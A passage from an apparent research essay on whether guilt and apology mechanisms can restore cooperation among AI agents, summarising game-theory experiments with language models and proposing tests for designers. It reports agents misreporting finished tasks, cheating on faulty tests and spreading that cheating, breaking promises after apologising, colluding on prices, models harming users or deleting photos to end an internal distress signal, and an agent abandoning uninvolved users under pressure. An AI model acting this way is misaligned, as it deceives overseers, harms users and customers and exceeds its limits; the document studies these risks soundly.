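Letting agents choose their partners might produce this kind of sorting. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) simulated populations of 16 learning agents over 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one round. Half of the agents in each population shared one type of reward, and the others had eight different types, some of which rewarded harmful behaviour. Certain moral types steered selfish agents towards cooperation. However, a selfish agent can also use partner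 choice to find cooperators to exploit.

A market could instead penalize defection in the points that operators compare. A payment such as the apology cost k does this, because the operator loses it whether or not the agent was trained with guilt.

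## What language-model agents do after they apologise

Many operators will deploy a general-purpose language model instead of training guilt into an agent. Such a model can write a fluent apology whether or not it then changes its behaviour. In *From Apology to Action*, published in November 2026, Grace Ufeoshi and colleagues tested four commercial models to measure how often they changed their behaviour after apologising: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3.

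### Invented conflicts and one later move

Each agent was paired with a copy of itself. The prompt stated that a round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma had just ended and gave a result that the researchers had chosen instead of letting the agents play. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in a message of at most 30 words, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse, trust repair and politeness. After the agents saw each other's decisions and messages, a second prompt asked each for its next move, which was the last thing recorded.

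The moves had neutral names, Option A for defecting and Option B for cooperating. Results came as penalty points, so lower scores were better.

| What the two agents did | Conventional version | Mild version | Harsh version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 each | 2 each | 5 each |
| One defected on a cooperator | defector 0, victim 10 | defector 0, victim 10 | defector 0, victim 10 |
| Both defected | 6 each | 8 each | 8 each |

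Defecting on a cooperator saves 2 points in the first two versions and 5 in the harsh one. In the harsh version, a pair loses 10 points in total whether both agents cooperate or only one does, so agents that take turns exploiting each other do exactly as well as steady cooperators. This makes it an awkward test of restored cooperation, because a defection that looks like a failed repair could be part of fair turn-taking.

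In 480 of the records, agents knew only the latest result. In another 7,680, they also knew the previous round's result and who had apologised for it, which the researchers had again set. In the remaining 480, agents could pay compensation. There were 8,640 records in total, with ten repetitions of every condition.

### Which wrongs prompt an apology

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, even if the other agent had defected too, and rarely when they had not defected. The same condition triggers non-social guilt. When given the extra history, both were over 95 percentage points more likely to apologise to an agent they had exploited than to one that had exploited them.

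For Claude, the gap in apology rates between exploiter and victim was 14 points with the extra history and 37 without it. Mistral had no gap without the extra history, because it apologised every time in both roles. With the extra history, it apologised to its exploiters 11 points more often than to its victims. A partner therefore could not learn who was to blame from Mistral's apologies.

Claude also apologised after some rounds of mutual cooperation, but only in the harsh version, where cooperating lost each agent 5 points. Its apologies depended heavily on whether the other agent had also apologised in the previous round. After exploiting a cooperator, Claude apologised in about 70% of trials if both agents had apologised in the previous round, but in 23% if only Claude had. After mutual defection, the figures were 98% and 42%. This dependence is a poor basis for repair, because a victim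 often has nothing to apologise for, and its silence would make Claude less likely to apologise the next time.

### Whether the culprit cooperates and the victim forgives

The next table covers free apologies by an agent that had just exploited a cooperator. It combines the trials with and without extra history.

| Model | Culprit cooperated next | Victim cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
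| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising, but their victims often retaliated anyway. Gemini's pairs returned to mutual cooperation in at most 46% of these trials.

After exploiting a cooperator, Claude cooperated next in 73% of trials when it apologised and 41% when it did not. Its victims cooperated next in 76% of trials when Claude apologised and 46% when it did not. After mutual defection, Claude cooperated in 79% of trials when it apologised and 51% when it did not. Mistral showed the opposite pattern after mutual defection, cooperating in 49% of trials when it apologised and 94% when it did not. These differences do not show that apologising affected cooperation, because the models chose when to apologise, and whatever led them to do so may also have influenced the next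 move.

High follow-through is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some rules that never apologise produce it too. A tit-for-tat agent that has exploited a cooperator cooperates in the next round, while its victim retaliates. Gemini's pairs followed roughly this pattern in about half of the trials. After mutual defection, tit-for-tat would keep defecting, whereas both agents in the GPT-5.5 and Gemini pairs apologised and almost always cooperated. But win-stay, lose-shift, another rule that never apologises, would also cooperate at that point.

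Language models can forgive without an apology. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered them in a tournament against 240 classical strategies and found that they started cooperatively, retaliated when provoked and were generous. *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes models such as Llama-3.3-70B that respond to early defections with cooperative moves intended to repair trust. Researchers have to measure any benefit from an apology against this tendency to forgive.

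### Promises that do not match the move

Agents sometimes didn't do what they had promised in their messages. In one trial, Claude exploited its partner, proposed that both choose Option B from then on, and then defected while the partner cooperated. In another, Mistral wrote "Let's cooperate next round", and both agents defected.

Other mismatches came from confusion about the options. Claude once proposed that both players "cooperate with OptionA", which is the defecting move, and both chose it. Claude kept its word, but it had mistaken defection for cooperation. Ufeoshi and colleagues picked these three cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common each kind of mismatch is.

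In the trials with compensation, Mistral apologised in all 30 after being the victim. It wrote of rebuilding trust and encouraged both agents to choose Option A, but then defected every time. In 21 of the 30 trials, its partner cooperated and lost out. Claude apologised 13 times after rounds in which it had cooperated, sometimes proposing Option A for both, and both agents then defected every time.

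The reasons that agents selected were no better a guide to their next moves. When a culprit chose trust repair as its reason, both agents cooperated next in about 74% of Claude's trials and 23% of Mistral's. A designer could reduce confusion over the names of moves by having each apology include the sender's intended next move as a code that software can check against the payoff table. This would catch a misnamed move before an agent acted on it, but it would not stop an agent from breaking its promise.

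### What optional payments changed

In the last 480 records, an agent that apologised could take over some of its partner's penalty points. No agent did so after cooperating. These are the results for agents that had exploited a cooperator, with 30 trials per model.

| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Culprit cooperated next | Victim cooperated next | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
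| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 35.7% | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Gemini's trials provide the best sign that a payment can persuade a victim to cooperate. In the 22 trials without a payment, the culprit always cooperated but the victim did so only four times. In the eight trials with a payment, the victim always cooperated. If payment were unrelated to the victim's response, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. However, Gemini chose when to pay, so something else about those eight trials, such as the wording of the message, may have contributed.

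Claude's results went in the opposite direction, with both agents cooperating in 21.4% of the trials with a payment and 56.2% of those with an apology alone. With so few trials, chance would produce a gap this large about 7 times in 100, so this is only weak evidence that payments reduce cooperation. The same comparison isn't possible for GPT-5.5, which apologised without paying only once, or for Mistral, which never did.

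Mistral's payments may have affected the payer more than the victim. In the earlier trials without payments or extra history, all 30 Mistral pairs that started with the first agent as victim ended with both agents defecting. When payments were possible, culprits cooperated in 21 of the 30 trials with the same starting point, but the victims still defected every time. The payments may not explain the change, because Ufeoshi and colleagues also accessed Mistral through a different service in the second experiment and left its temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, at the default.

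To deter defection, a payment has to exceed what the culprit gained by defecting, which was 2 points in two versions of the game and 5 in the harsh version. The average payments ranged from 3.5 to 5.0 points, so all were above 2 but none was above 5. Because each average combines all three versions, it does not show how many culprits in the harsh version paid enough.

Full compensation would require a larger transfer. If the victim has 10 penalty points, the apologising agent would have to take on 8 of them in the first two versions, and 5 in the harsh one, to bring the victim back to its score under mutual cooperation. In one trial, Gemini took on 5 points and explained that it was sharing the penalty equally. In the first two versions, that leaves the victim with 5 points instead of the 2 it would have had under mutual cooperation.

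Mistral also paid in all 30 trials after mutual defection, giving an average of 2 points. Both agents cooperated next in eight of these trials, and both defected in 21. If the two agents had paid each other the same amount, the payments would have cancelled out.

In all these cases, the points the agents gave up came from the score of a round they had never played, and that score did not count towards anything later. The results therefore don't show that an agent would give up its owner's money.

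The experiment also recorded only one move after each apology, and every agent faced a copy of itself. A victim running on another model might respond differently, given the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mistral. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have newer models than those tested, and the four tested models differed too much to assume that their successors behave alike.

### Messages assigned by experimenters

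In a fair test of apologies, experimenters would choose at random which agents can send one. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) did something similar with ordinary messages in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They had pairs of small open models play ten rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each agent sent one non-binding sentence before every round.

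Agents changed their move between rounds 64% of the time on average without messages, and 19% of the time with them. Messages also raised the rate of mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Free text can therefore change what language models do without changing the payoffs.

It is unclear how far this applies to apologies. The messages were about the coming round in general, and the experiment did not separate apologies from other messages. Two of the four models also switched moves in more than 90% of rounds when they could not communicate, so there was unusually erratic behaviour for the messages to correct. Five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting became less stable with messages.

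### Regret on a partner's face

An agent can also show regret without words. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), language models played 20 rounds against a scripted partner with a computer-generated face. After each round, the model received an uncaptioned picture of the face. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 2.

Partners with cooperative expressions showed regret after exploiting the model and joy after mutual cooperation. Partners with competitive expressions did the reverse. A third group stayed neutral. The researchers also varied the partner's stated reputation and its strategy, which was either generous or extortionate. The extortionate partner took the larger share and cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating.

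The table gives the effect of each factor on cooperation as partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding variation due to the other factors, so the figures in a row need not add up to 1. The figures for people come from an earlier study with the same design.

| Who played | Partner's strategy | Partner's reputation | Partner's expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
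| People | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.957 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.030 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.011 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.863 | 0.238 | 0.039 |

The partner's moves affected cooperation far more than its expressions did. In the first study, which covered the three older models and the human data, cooperation averaged 54.6% with cooperative expressions and 43.6% with competitive ones. The second study used the three newer models, which reason in text before they answer. They cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Expressions had no significant overall effect on their moves, and only Gemini 3 responded measurably to them.

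Before each round, the researchers asked the newer models how likely their partner was to cooperate. The partner's facial expressions clearly affected the answers (0.102, compared with 0.003 for the models' moves). The models expected more cooperation from a partner with cooperative expressions but did not cooperate more themselves.

This may be sensible caution. Extortionate partners were the main ones to show regret after exploitation, because generous ones always rewarded cooperation. A partner that looks sorry but keeps exploiting is faking regret. In one such case, Claude 4.6 wrote that the partner's sad face was encouraging but that it "must follow through with my punishment response", and that it would cooperate again once the partner did. De Melo and colleagues warn that explanations like this may not reflect how a model reaches its decision.

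The design also cannot separate the effect of regret from that of joy. A partner that showed regret after exploiting the model also showed joy after mutual cooperation, so either expression could have produced the effect in the older models. The partners followed fixed scripts, so forgiving a partner could not make it behave better than its script allowed.

### The last round

The newer models differed most when no further rounds could follow. These are the players that cooperated with a generous partner in round 20.

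| Partner's expressions | Claude 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 71 of 111 |
| Neutral | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 46 of 106 |
| Competitive | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 54 of 112 |

GPT-5.2 always took the extra points at the end, while Claude 4.6 never did. With Gemini 3, a regretful partner fared no better than a neutral one, and one that had looked pleased to exploit others fared much worse. People responded more to the cooperative face, cooperating in 64% of cases with it and 43% with the neutral one.

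These results limit what we can conclude from GPT-5.5's perfect record after paying for an apology, which consists of single moves in a game that the prompt described as repeated. GPT-5.2, an earlier model from the same developer, cooperated with generous partners for most of the game, then defected on all of them in the last round. In the overnight exchange of computing time, agent A could apologise sincerely in every earlier week and still fail B on the last night of the contract. To reduce this risk, the two owners could leave the end date open or hold back a deposit until the last job is done.

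### What keeps language models cooperating without apologies

In some settings, a designer may be able to leave apologies out. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several alternatives across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each instructed to maximise its own points.

In a single round with no other arrangement, the modern models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. The table shows what share of the possible gain from full cooperation the models achieved. The third column shows that share after a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

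| Arrangement | Share of the gain, four games | Share after selection | Points per round in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 1.10 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% | 1.77 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 32% | not calculated | 1.41 |
| The same, plus the records of past partners | 23% | not calculated | 1.36 |
| A mediator that can play for both | 70% | 100% | 1.83 |
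| A contract with payments | 80% | 100% | 1.84 |

Tewolde and colleagues did not count free messages as a mechanism, because defecting in a single round earns more than cooperating, whatever the players have told each other. A free apology doesn't change that, so it can only help if something else, such as further rounds, gives the victim a way to respond.

The contract is the mechanism most similar to a paid apology. The models proposed payments that depended on each player's move, voted on the proposals, and could accept or reject the winning one. With these payoffs, a defector has to pay a cooperator more than 1 point to make cooperation the better choice, the same minimum as for apologies under an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the contracts the models proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did.

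The main difference is that a contract's payments are enforced, while Gemini could decline to pay in the apology experiment and did so in 22 of 30 trials. A designer who can enforce payments would do better to agree on them in advance than to hope that the culprit offers enough.

Repetition worked well for fixed pairs, as in the overnight exchange, without messages or a third party. Records of past behaviour worked much less well. When partners changed every round, models defected 80% to 100% of the time on a partner that had defected in the previous round. An explanation or a record of compensation could be most useful in that setting, but *CoopEval* did not test either.

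Models are sometimes more forgiving towards strangers than this. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), several open models cooperated more than 80% of the time when told that their partner would change every round, compared with 28.5% for people. The models and prompts were different, and the partners in that experiment had no memory, so a cooperation rate measured in one setting is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

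Results for larger groups also raise the question of who would punish culprits. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could contribute any number of them to a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared a pool, each contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Agents could also join an institution where members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other.

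The four conventional models contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens and never free-rode, defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and free-rode 69% of the time. The free-riding rate was 51% for o1-preview and 30% for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, each from a single run. At its medium setting, o3-mini contributed about 11 tokens and never free-rode.

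These models are now old, and later results do not support a simple rule that reasoning reduces cooperation. In *CoopEval*, models that answered without reasoning also defected in single rounds, and the reasoning models tested by de Melo and colleagues cooperated readily with generous partners.

A culprit has little reason to give up some of its payoff to apologise if staying silent has no consequences. People in the experiment on which the game was based punished 1.66 times for every reward, but every language model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. In a two-player game, the victim can retaliate by defecting, and Mistral's victims almost always did. In a group where punishing uses up an agent's own tokens, designers should not count on language models to punish unprompted.

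### How much of the chain has been observed

For an apology to restore cooperation after an accident, the culprit has to notice what it did, apologise and cooperate. The victim then has to cooperate too, and both have to keep cooperating. Ufeoshi and colleagues observed the middle steps. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised for their own defections and then cooperated, and the victim's cooperation restored cooperation between the two in some trials but not in others.

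The experiment did not test whether agents notice their own failures, because the prompt described what had happened. The prompt also never described a defection as an accident, which is the case apology is supposed to handle best. No one has yet observed whether the restored cooperation lasts beyond a single move. It is also unknown whether the apology causes any of the later steps, since the same models might have cooperated just as often without being able to apologise.

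## Testing the mechanism before relying on it

To test whether an apology causes the cooperation that follows it, designers can copy a relationship between agents partway through and change one event in the copy, which is impossible with people. They can then raise the error rate, add exploiters and introduce unfamiliar partners, before the agents control anything valuable.

### Running the same agents without it

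Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, developed such a test for pricing software. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets. Among the trained agents that earned the same near-monopoly profits against their own copies, only some punished a price cut, so profits alone could not have shown which ones did.

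For the overnight exchange of computing time, a designer could save the state of both agents after 20 nights and run these copies.

| Copy | What A does on night 21 | What A can send B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | runs B's job | nothing |
| 2 | fails to run B's job | nothing |
| 3 | fails to run B's job | a neutral message |
| 4 | fails to run B's job | an apology |
| 5 | fails to run B's job | an apology with a payment |

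Copy 2 is the baseline. If cooperation recovers as quickly there as in copies 4 and 5, the agents don't need the mechanism. If copy 3 does as well as copy 4, any message would have worked. The failure should be real, for example a disk that fills up, so that the test also shows whether A notices it.

All copies should use the same random seeds, but they can still give different answers. When Tran and Yu ran pairs of copies without forcing any move, models they ran on their own machines gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls, while models they reached through OpenAI's interface did so in only 23–45%. Designers who rent a model therefore need more repetitions. With 30 independent trials, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 takes about 250 trials.

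Tran and Yu also confirmed that their test detected agents they had instructed to punish. The equivalent for a test of apology is a victim instructed to forgive anyone who apologises. If the test shows no effect of apology even with that victim, the test is faulty.

The designer should also test a single shared agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) presents four environments in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. A single scheduler for both owners' machines might therefore work better than two agents with a good apology rule, if the owners can agree on a scheduler.

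### What to record

Five measures cover the steps from a wrong to its repair. The designer should calculate them from the system's records, because agents' accounts can be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial of language-model agents in which several agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not.

- **Apologies when at fault:** the share of an agent's unjustified defections for which it apologises.
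- **Apologies when not at fault:** the share of all other rounds after which it apologises.
- **Follow-through:** the share of apologies after which the apologiser cooperates, both in the next round and over the next ten.
- **Reciprocation:** the share of apologies after which the victim cooperates in the next round.
- **Net gain from faking:** what an agent earns by defecting and apologising, minus what it would have earned by cooperating, counted to the end of the encounter.

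Because most rounds involve no wrong, an agent that rarely apologises when it is not at fault can still produce a large share of mistaken apologies. Suppose an agent is at fault in 5% of rounds and apologises in 90% of those, but also in 2% of the others. About 30% of its apologies are then for rounds in which it did nothing wrong.

A group can also reach a good result without using the mechanism. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) studied teams in which an agent could give up some reward to discover a hazard that threatened a teammate. Automatically improving the prompts raised one model's team success from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents that checked for hazards fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The model had learned to exploit a pattern in the hazards' locations. Removing the pattern cut success to 12.5%, and reversing it cut success to zero. Agents trained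 to repair cooperation could similarly learn that accidents in the simulator always happen on certain nights, and ignore apologies.

### An invented log in which everything looks fine

The following log is invented. Five agents exchange computing time, and each pair meets ten times, for a total of 100 interactions and 200 moves. An agent loses 1 point when it runs a partner's job and gains 2 when a partner runs its job. An agent that apologises gives its victim 0.5 points, and victims always forgive.

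Four agents are honest. They defect by accident four times, each time in the fifth meeting between a different pair of honest agents. The fifth agent is a faker that defects in every odd-numbered meeting, apologises, and cooperates in the next one.

| Measure | Honest agents | Faker | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative moves | 156 of 160 | 20 of 40 | 176 of 200 |
| Apologies when at fault | 4 of 4 | 20 of 20 | 24 of 24 |
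| Apologies when not at fault | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-through in the next round | 4 of 4 | 20 of 20 | 24 of 24 |
| Reciprocation | 4 of 4 | 20 of 20 | 24 of 24 |
| Average points per interaction | 0.79 | 1.25 | 0.88 |

The group cooperates in 88% of its moves, every culprit apologises, and every apology restores mutual cooperation. The problem is visible only in the points, because the faker earns 1.5 points each time it defects and apologises, compared with 1 for cooperating. It finishes with 50 points instead of the 40 it would have earned by always cooperating.

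A baseline run shows how much of this is due to the mechanism. In that run, the honest agents play tit-for-tat, no agent can apologise, and everything else stays the same.

| Result | No apologies | Apologies at 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative moves in the group | 68% | 88% |
| Average total for an honest agent | 29 | 31.5 |
| Total for the faker | 20 | 50 |

The mechanism helps the honest agents by ending the feuds that follow their accidents. But it also turns the faker's strategy from a losing one into the highest-scoring one in the group, so owners who copy whatever scores highest will copy the faker. If apologizing meant losing 1.5 points, the same behaviour would leave the faker with 30 points, and it would do better to cooperate.

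Follow-through failed to expose the faker because it covered only one round. Over the next ten meetings, or all that remain if there are fewer, the honest culprits never defect again, while the faker usually defects two meetings after its previous offence.

### Errors, exploiters and strangers

Once the baseline shows a benefit, the designer can make conditions harder, one at a time.

| Change | What to measure | What failure looks like | What to revisit |
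|---|---|---|---|
| Execution errors in 0, 1, 5 and 10% of moves | rounds until both agents cooperate again | recovery no better than with contrite tit-for-tat | what triggers guilt; whether apology is needed |
| Perception errors at the same rates | the same, plus apologies when not at fault | feuds, or agents paying for wrongs they did not commit | comparison of logs; lenience |
| Unrepentant defectors as 5, 10, 25 and 50% of the group | honest agents' points against the defectors' | honest agents keep helping defectors | whether guilt is social; when to stop cooperating |
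| Fakers in the same shares | net gain from faking | a gain above zero | apology price; detection; limit on apologies |
| Agents from several developers | every measure, for each pairing | repair works only between copies | message format; what agents know about each other |
| A last round that is announced or hidden | cooperation and follow-through near the end | cooperation collapses when agents know the end | end date; deposits |

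Apology mainly remedies execution errors, so a test that mixes them with another kind of error can make a good apology rule look bad. It can also lead the designer to increase the payoff an agent must give up to apologize, even though that amount didn't cause the problem.

The fakers should follow several strategies. One could defect every time, another could alternate as in the invented log, and a third could behave well for 50 rounds before it starts defecting. The designer should look for the share of fakers in the population at which they begin to earn more than honest agents. Replacing the lowest earners with copies of the highest after each run shows whether the mechanism survives once owners start copying the most successful agents.

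Tests that use only copies of one model can understate or overstate how well the mechanism works. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages in which all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected simultaneously. In other tests, copies might recover smoothly because they happen to share a convention that other developers' agents don't know.

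Agents may also treat a partner differently because of its name. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, had Claude Opus 4.8 work alongside an agent that needed some of its resources. It shared them in 51% of runs when the other agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but in only 15% when the other was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Only the label had a clear effect, not the underlying model. Each mixed pairing should therefore be tested with true labels, swapped labels and no labels, to show whether agents forgive because of the apology or because the partner has a familiar name.

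For the final test, the designer should run identical series of encounters and announce the end in half of them. If an agent repairs every failure until the announced last job and then defects, it has been responding to the future value of the relationship. That may be acceptable if a deposit covers the last job.

### When other agents manufacture guilt

In the evolutionary models, complaining cannot make an agent feel guilty. But language models respond to complaints and signs of distress, so a partner may be able to induce or increase guilt in them.

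Shapira and colleagues documented an agent that wronged several researchers by publishing their names without their consent. When one of them confronted it, the agent apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and each larger remedy as insufficient. The agent deleted records from its memory, agreed to leave the server where it worked, and stopped helping people who had nothing to do with the dispute. It refused only to erase its memory completely. The episode ended when the agent's owner told it that it could stay.

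Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agent "conflates remediation with obedience". They contrast this case with another attempted manipulation, which failed because the agents recognised the pattern. In this case the accusation was true, which made the pressure harder to dismiss. This is a single case, staged by researchers who were trying to make the agents fail, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

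A counter like the one in the social-guilt model would have limited the damage, because it lets an agent settle each wrong only once. A language-model agent needs a similar rule that doesn't depend on its own judgement. The system could cap the remedy at the verified loss or the agreed price, and send any further demand to the owner.

Cassel and colleagues measured how strongly distress alone can influence an agent. They told Claude Opus 4.8 that it had about 12 minutes left and needed all of them for its own task. It then saw a message from another agent working on a mathematical proof, and could either reply or continue its own work. The message came in five versions, and Claude made 150 decisions for each.

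| What the other agent wrote about its work | Times Claude stopped to reply |
|---|---|
| It was making steady progress | 2 |
| It was slower than hoped but had a plan | 0 |
| The proof was not working and it was regrouping | 1 |
| It had been stuck for hours, was frustrated and doubted it could finish | 142 |
| It was stuck, exhausted and felt like a failure | 150 |

The jump is abrupt, even though a separate model that rated the messages gave the third and fourth the same distress score. But the agent in the third is regrouping, while the one in the fourth appears to need help, so Claude may have been responding to need as well as to emotion. Neither message accused Claude of anything, so this is evidence about sympathy rather than guilt.

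The choice was also artificial. In longer sessions, where agents found such messages on a shared forum while they worked, Claude comforted or praised the struggling agent in 15% of runs and offered help in 3%. Still, a partner that learns which words make an agent abandon its work has a reason to use them whether or not they are true. In another of the study's environments, agents that wanted a place in a queue occasionally tried to deceive the agent that held it, but the targeted agent generally recognized the deception.

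A designer can test for manufactured guilt with three scripted partners. One complains about failures that never happened, one complains about real failures but rejects every remedy, and one expresses distress without blaming anyone. The useful measure is what the agent gives up divided by the loss it caused. A ratio above 1, apart from any agreed penalty, means partners can gain by blaming the agent. The test should also count the losses of uninvolved users, who bore much of the loss from appeasement in the case above.

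The guilt cost γ is a deduction from an agent's payoff, but a developer could instead try to produce guilt as an unpleasant internal state. Two press reports suggest caution about this. *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away* (McRae, 2026) describes tests in which a handful of models chose actions that harmed the user if this eased an internal distress signal. *Researchers found a 'pain' signal inside AI models* (Lake, 2026) reports that strengthening such a signal led models to override their safeguards and delete a user's family photos, though the research does not show that AI can suffer. An agent with this kind of guilt might look for the quickest way to end the signal, even if that left the harm unrepaired.

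### What forgiveness teaches the agents that watch

Forgiving a culprit may be best for its victim but still encourage other agents to do the same wrong. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade cheating and required agents to report a task they could not complete. In most experiments, agents could read their teammates' submissions.

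These results come from different experiments with the same OpenAI model.

| What an agent saw in the team's record | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the culprit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

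The third row is the closest to an apology that carries a penalty, because observers learn that the act was wrong and that the culprit lost something. In the same experiment, 96% of agents cheated when the acceptance stood. The note lowered that share, but most agents still copied the cheat. If an observer reads forgiveness as acceptance, a public apology may do little to discourage imitation.

The comparison is limited because none of the experiments included an apology or a victim. The record also showed agents how to pass a test that honest work could not pass, whereas failing to run a partner's job requires no special method. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

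Cheating also spread without any label of approval. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The effect on new tasks was strongest within a single conversation and largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

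These findings favour separating forgiving an agent from accepting what it did. If A returned made-up results, B can resume cooperating with A, but the system should first cancel the results and any credit A received for them. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of Vaid's agents cheated if the record carried no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. The system should therefore record the act as wrong before it announces the reconciliation.

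The public record of offences helps strangers avoid fakers, but it could also spread methods of cheating. A reasonable compromise is to publish that A broke a rule and what penalty it received, and give the details only to whoever judges the case. Nobody has yet shown that removing a rejected cheat from the record stops the spread, and Vaid suggests testing this. A designer can test both ideas by showing different versions of the same incident to agents that took no part in it and counting how many then defect.

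### When the repaired relationship harms somebody else

The measures so far cover only the agents in the relationship. Two competing sellers can face the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, with high prices as cooperation and undercutting as defection. If one seller cuts its price by accident, a price war may follow, which benefits customers. An apology that restores high prices the next day would score perfectly on follow-through and reciprocation, even though customers would pay more.

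Agents can easily reach such arrangements. Anthropic placed three to eight of them in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Removing the apology channel would therefore not be enough to prevent collusion, though giving competitors a private channel makes collusion easier.

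An apology that costs enough to deter cheating may even strengthen a cartel. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion* describes evidence that pricing agents avoid cutting prices partly because they expect retaliation. If an apology costs less than undercutting earns, a seller can undercut, apologise and undercut again, which weakens the cartel. If it costs more, the cartel survives accidental price cuts as well as honest cooperation survives mistakes.

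*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted concern about price wars into agents' written plans, and prices rose. An agent that feels guilty about starting a price war would have a similar concern built in.

Mixing agents from different developers is not a dependable safeguard against collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents generally weakened collusion, but differences in model size could strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion. It also cites a study in which an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a prompt prohibiting it did not.

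The designer should therefore include the points of customers, or of anyone else the agents affect, in the test results. The designer can also use Tran and Yu's copying method to force a price cut. If the cut leads the agent to apologise to its competitor, the guilt rule is counting competition as a wrong.

The same problem can arise when one agent supervises another. A crude guilt rule would penalise an agent for reporting another agent's misconduct, because the report leaves the other agent worse off. Cassel and colleagues warn that concern for other agents could lead a monitor to side with the agent it is checking, though they have not shown that this happens. Reporting a violation, refusing to join one and obeying a legitimate shutdown order should never count as wrongs, and tests should cover all three.

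### Who decides which agent was at fault

Neither A nor B should settle a dispute between them, because each gains from a verdict in its favour. Disputes should first be checked against the tamper-proof log that paid apologies already require. A neutral scheduler could keep this log, recording when each job arrived, whether it ran and whether the result passed a check, so that most disputes would need no judgement.

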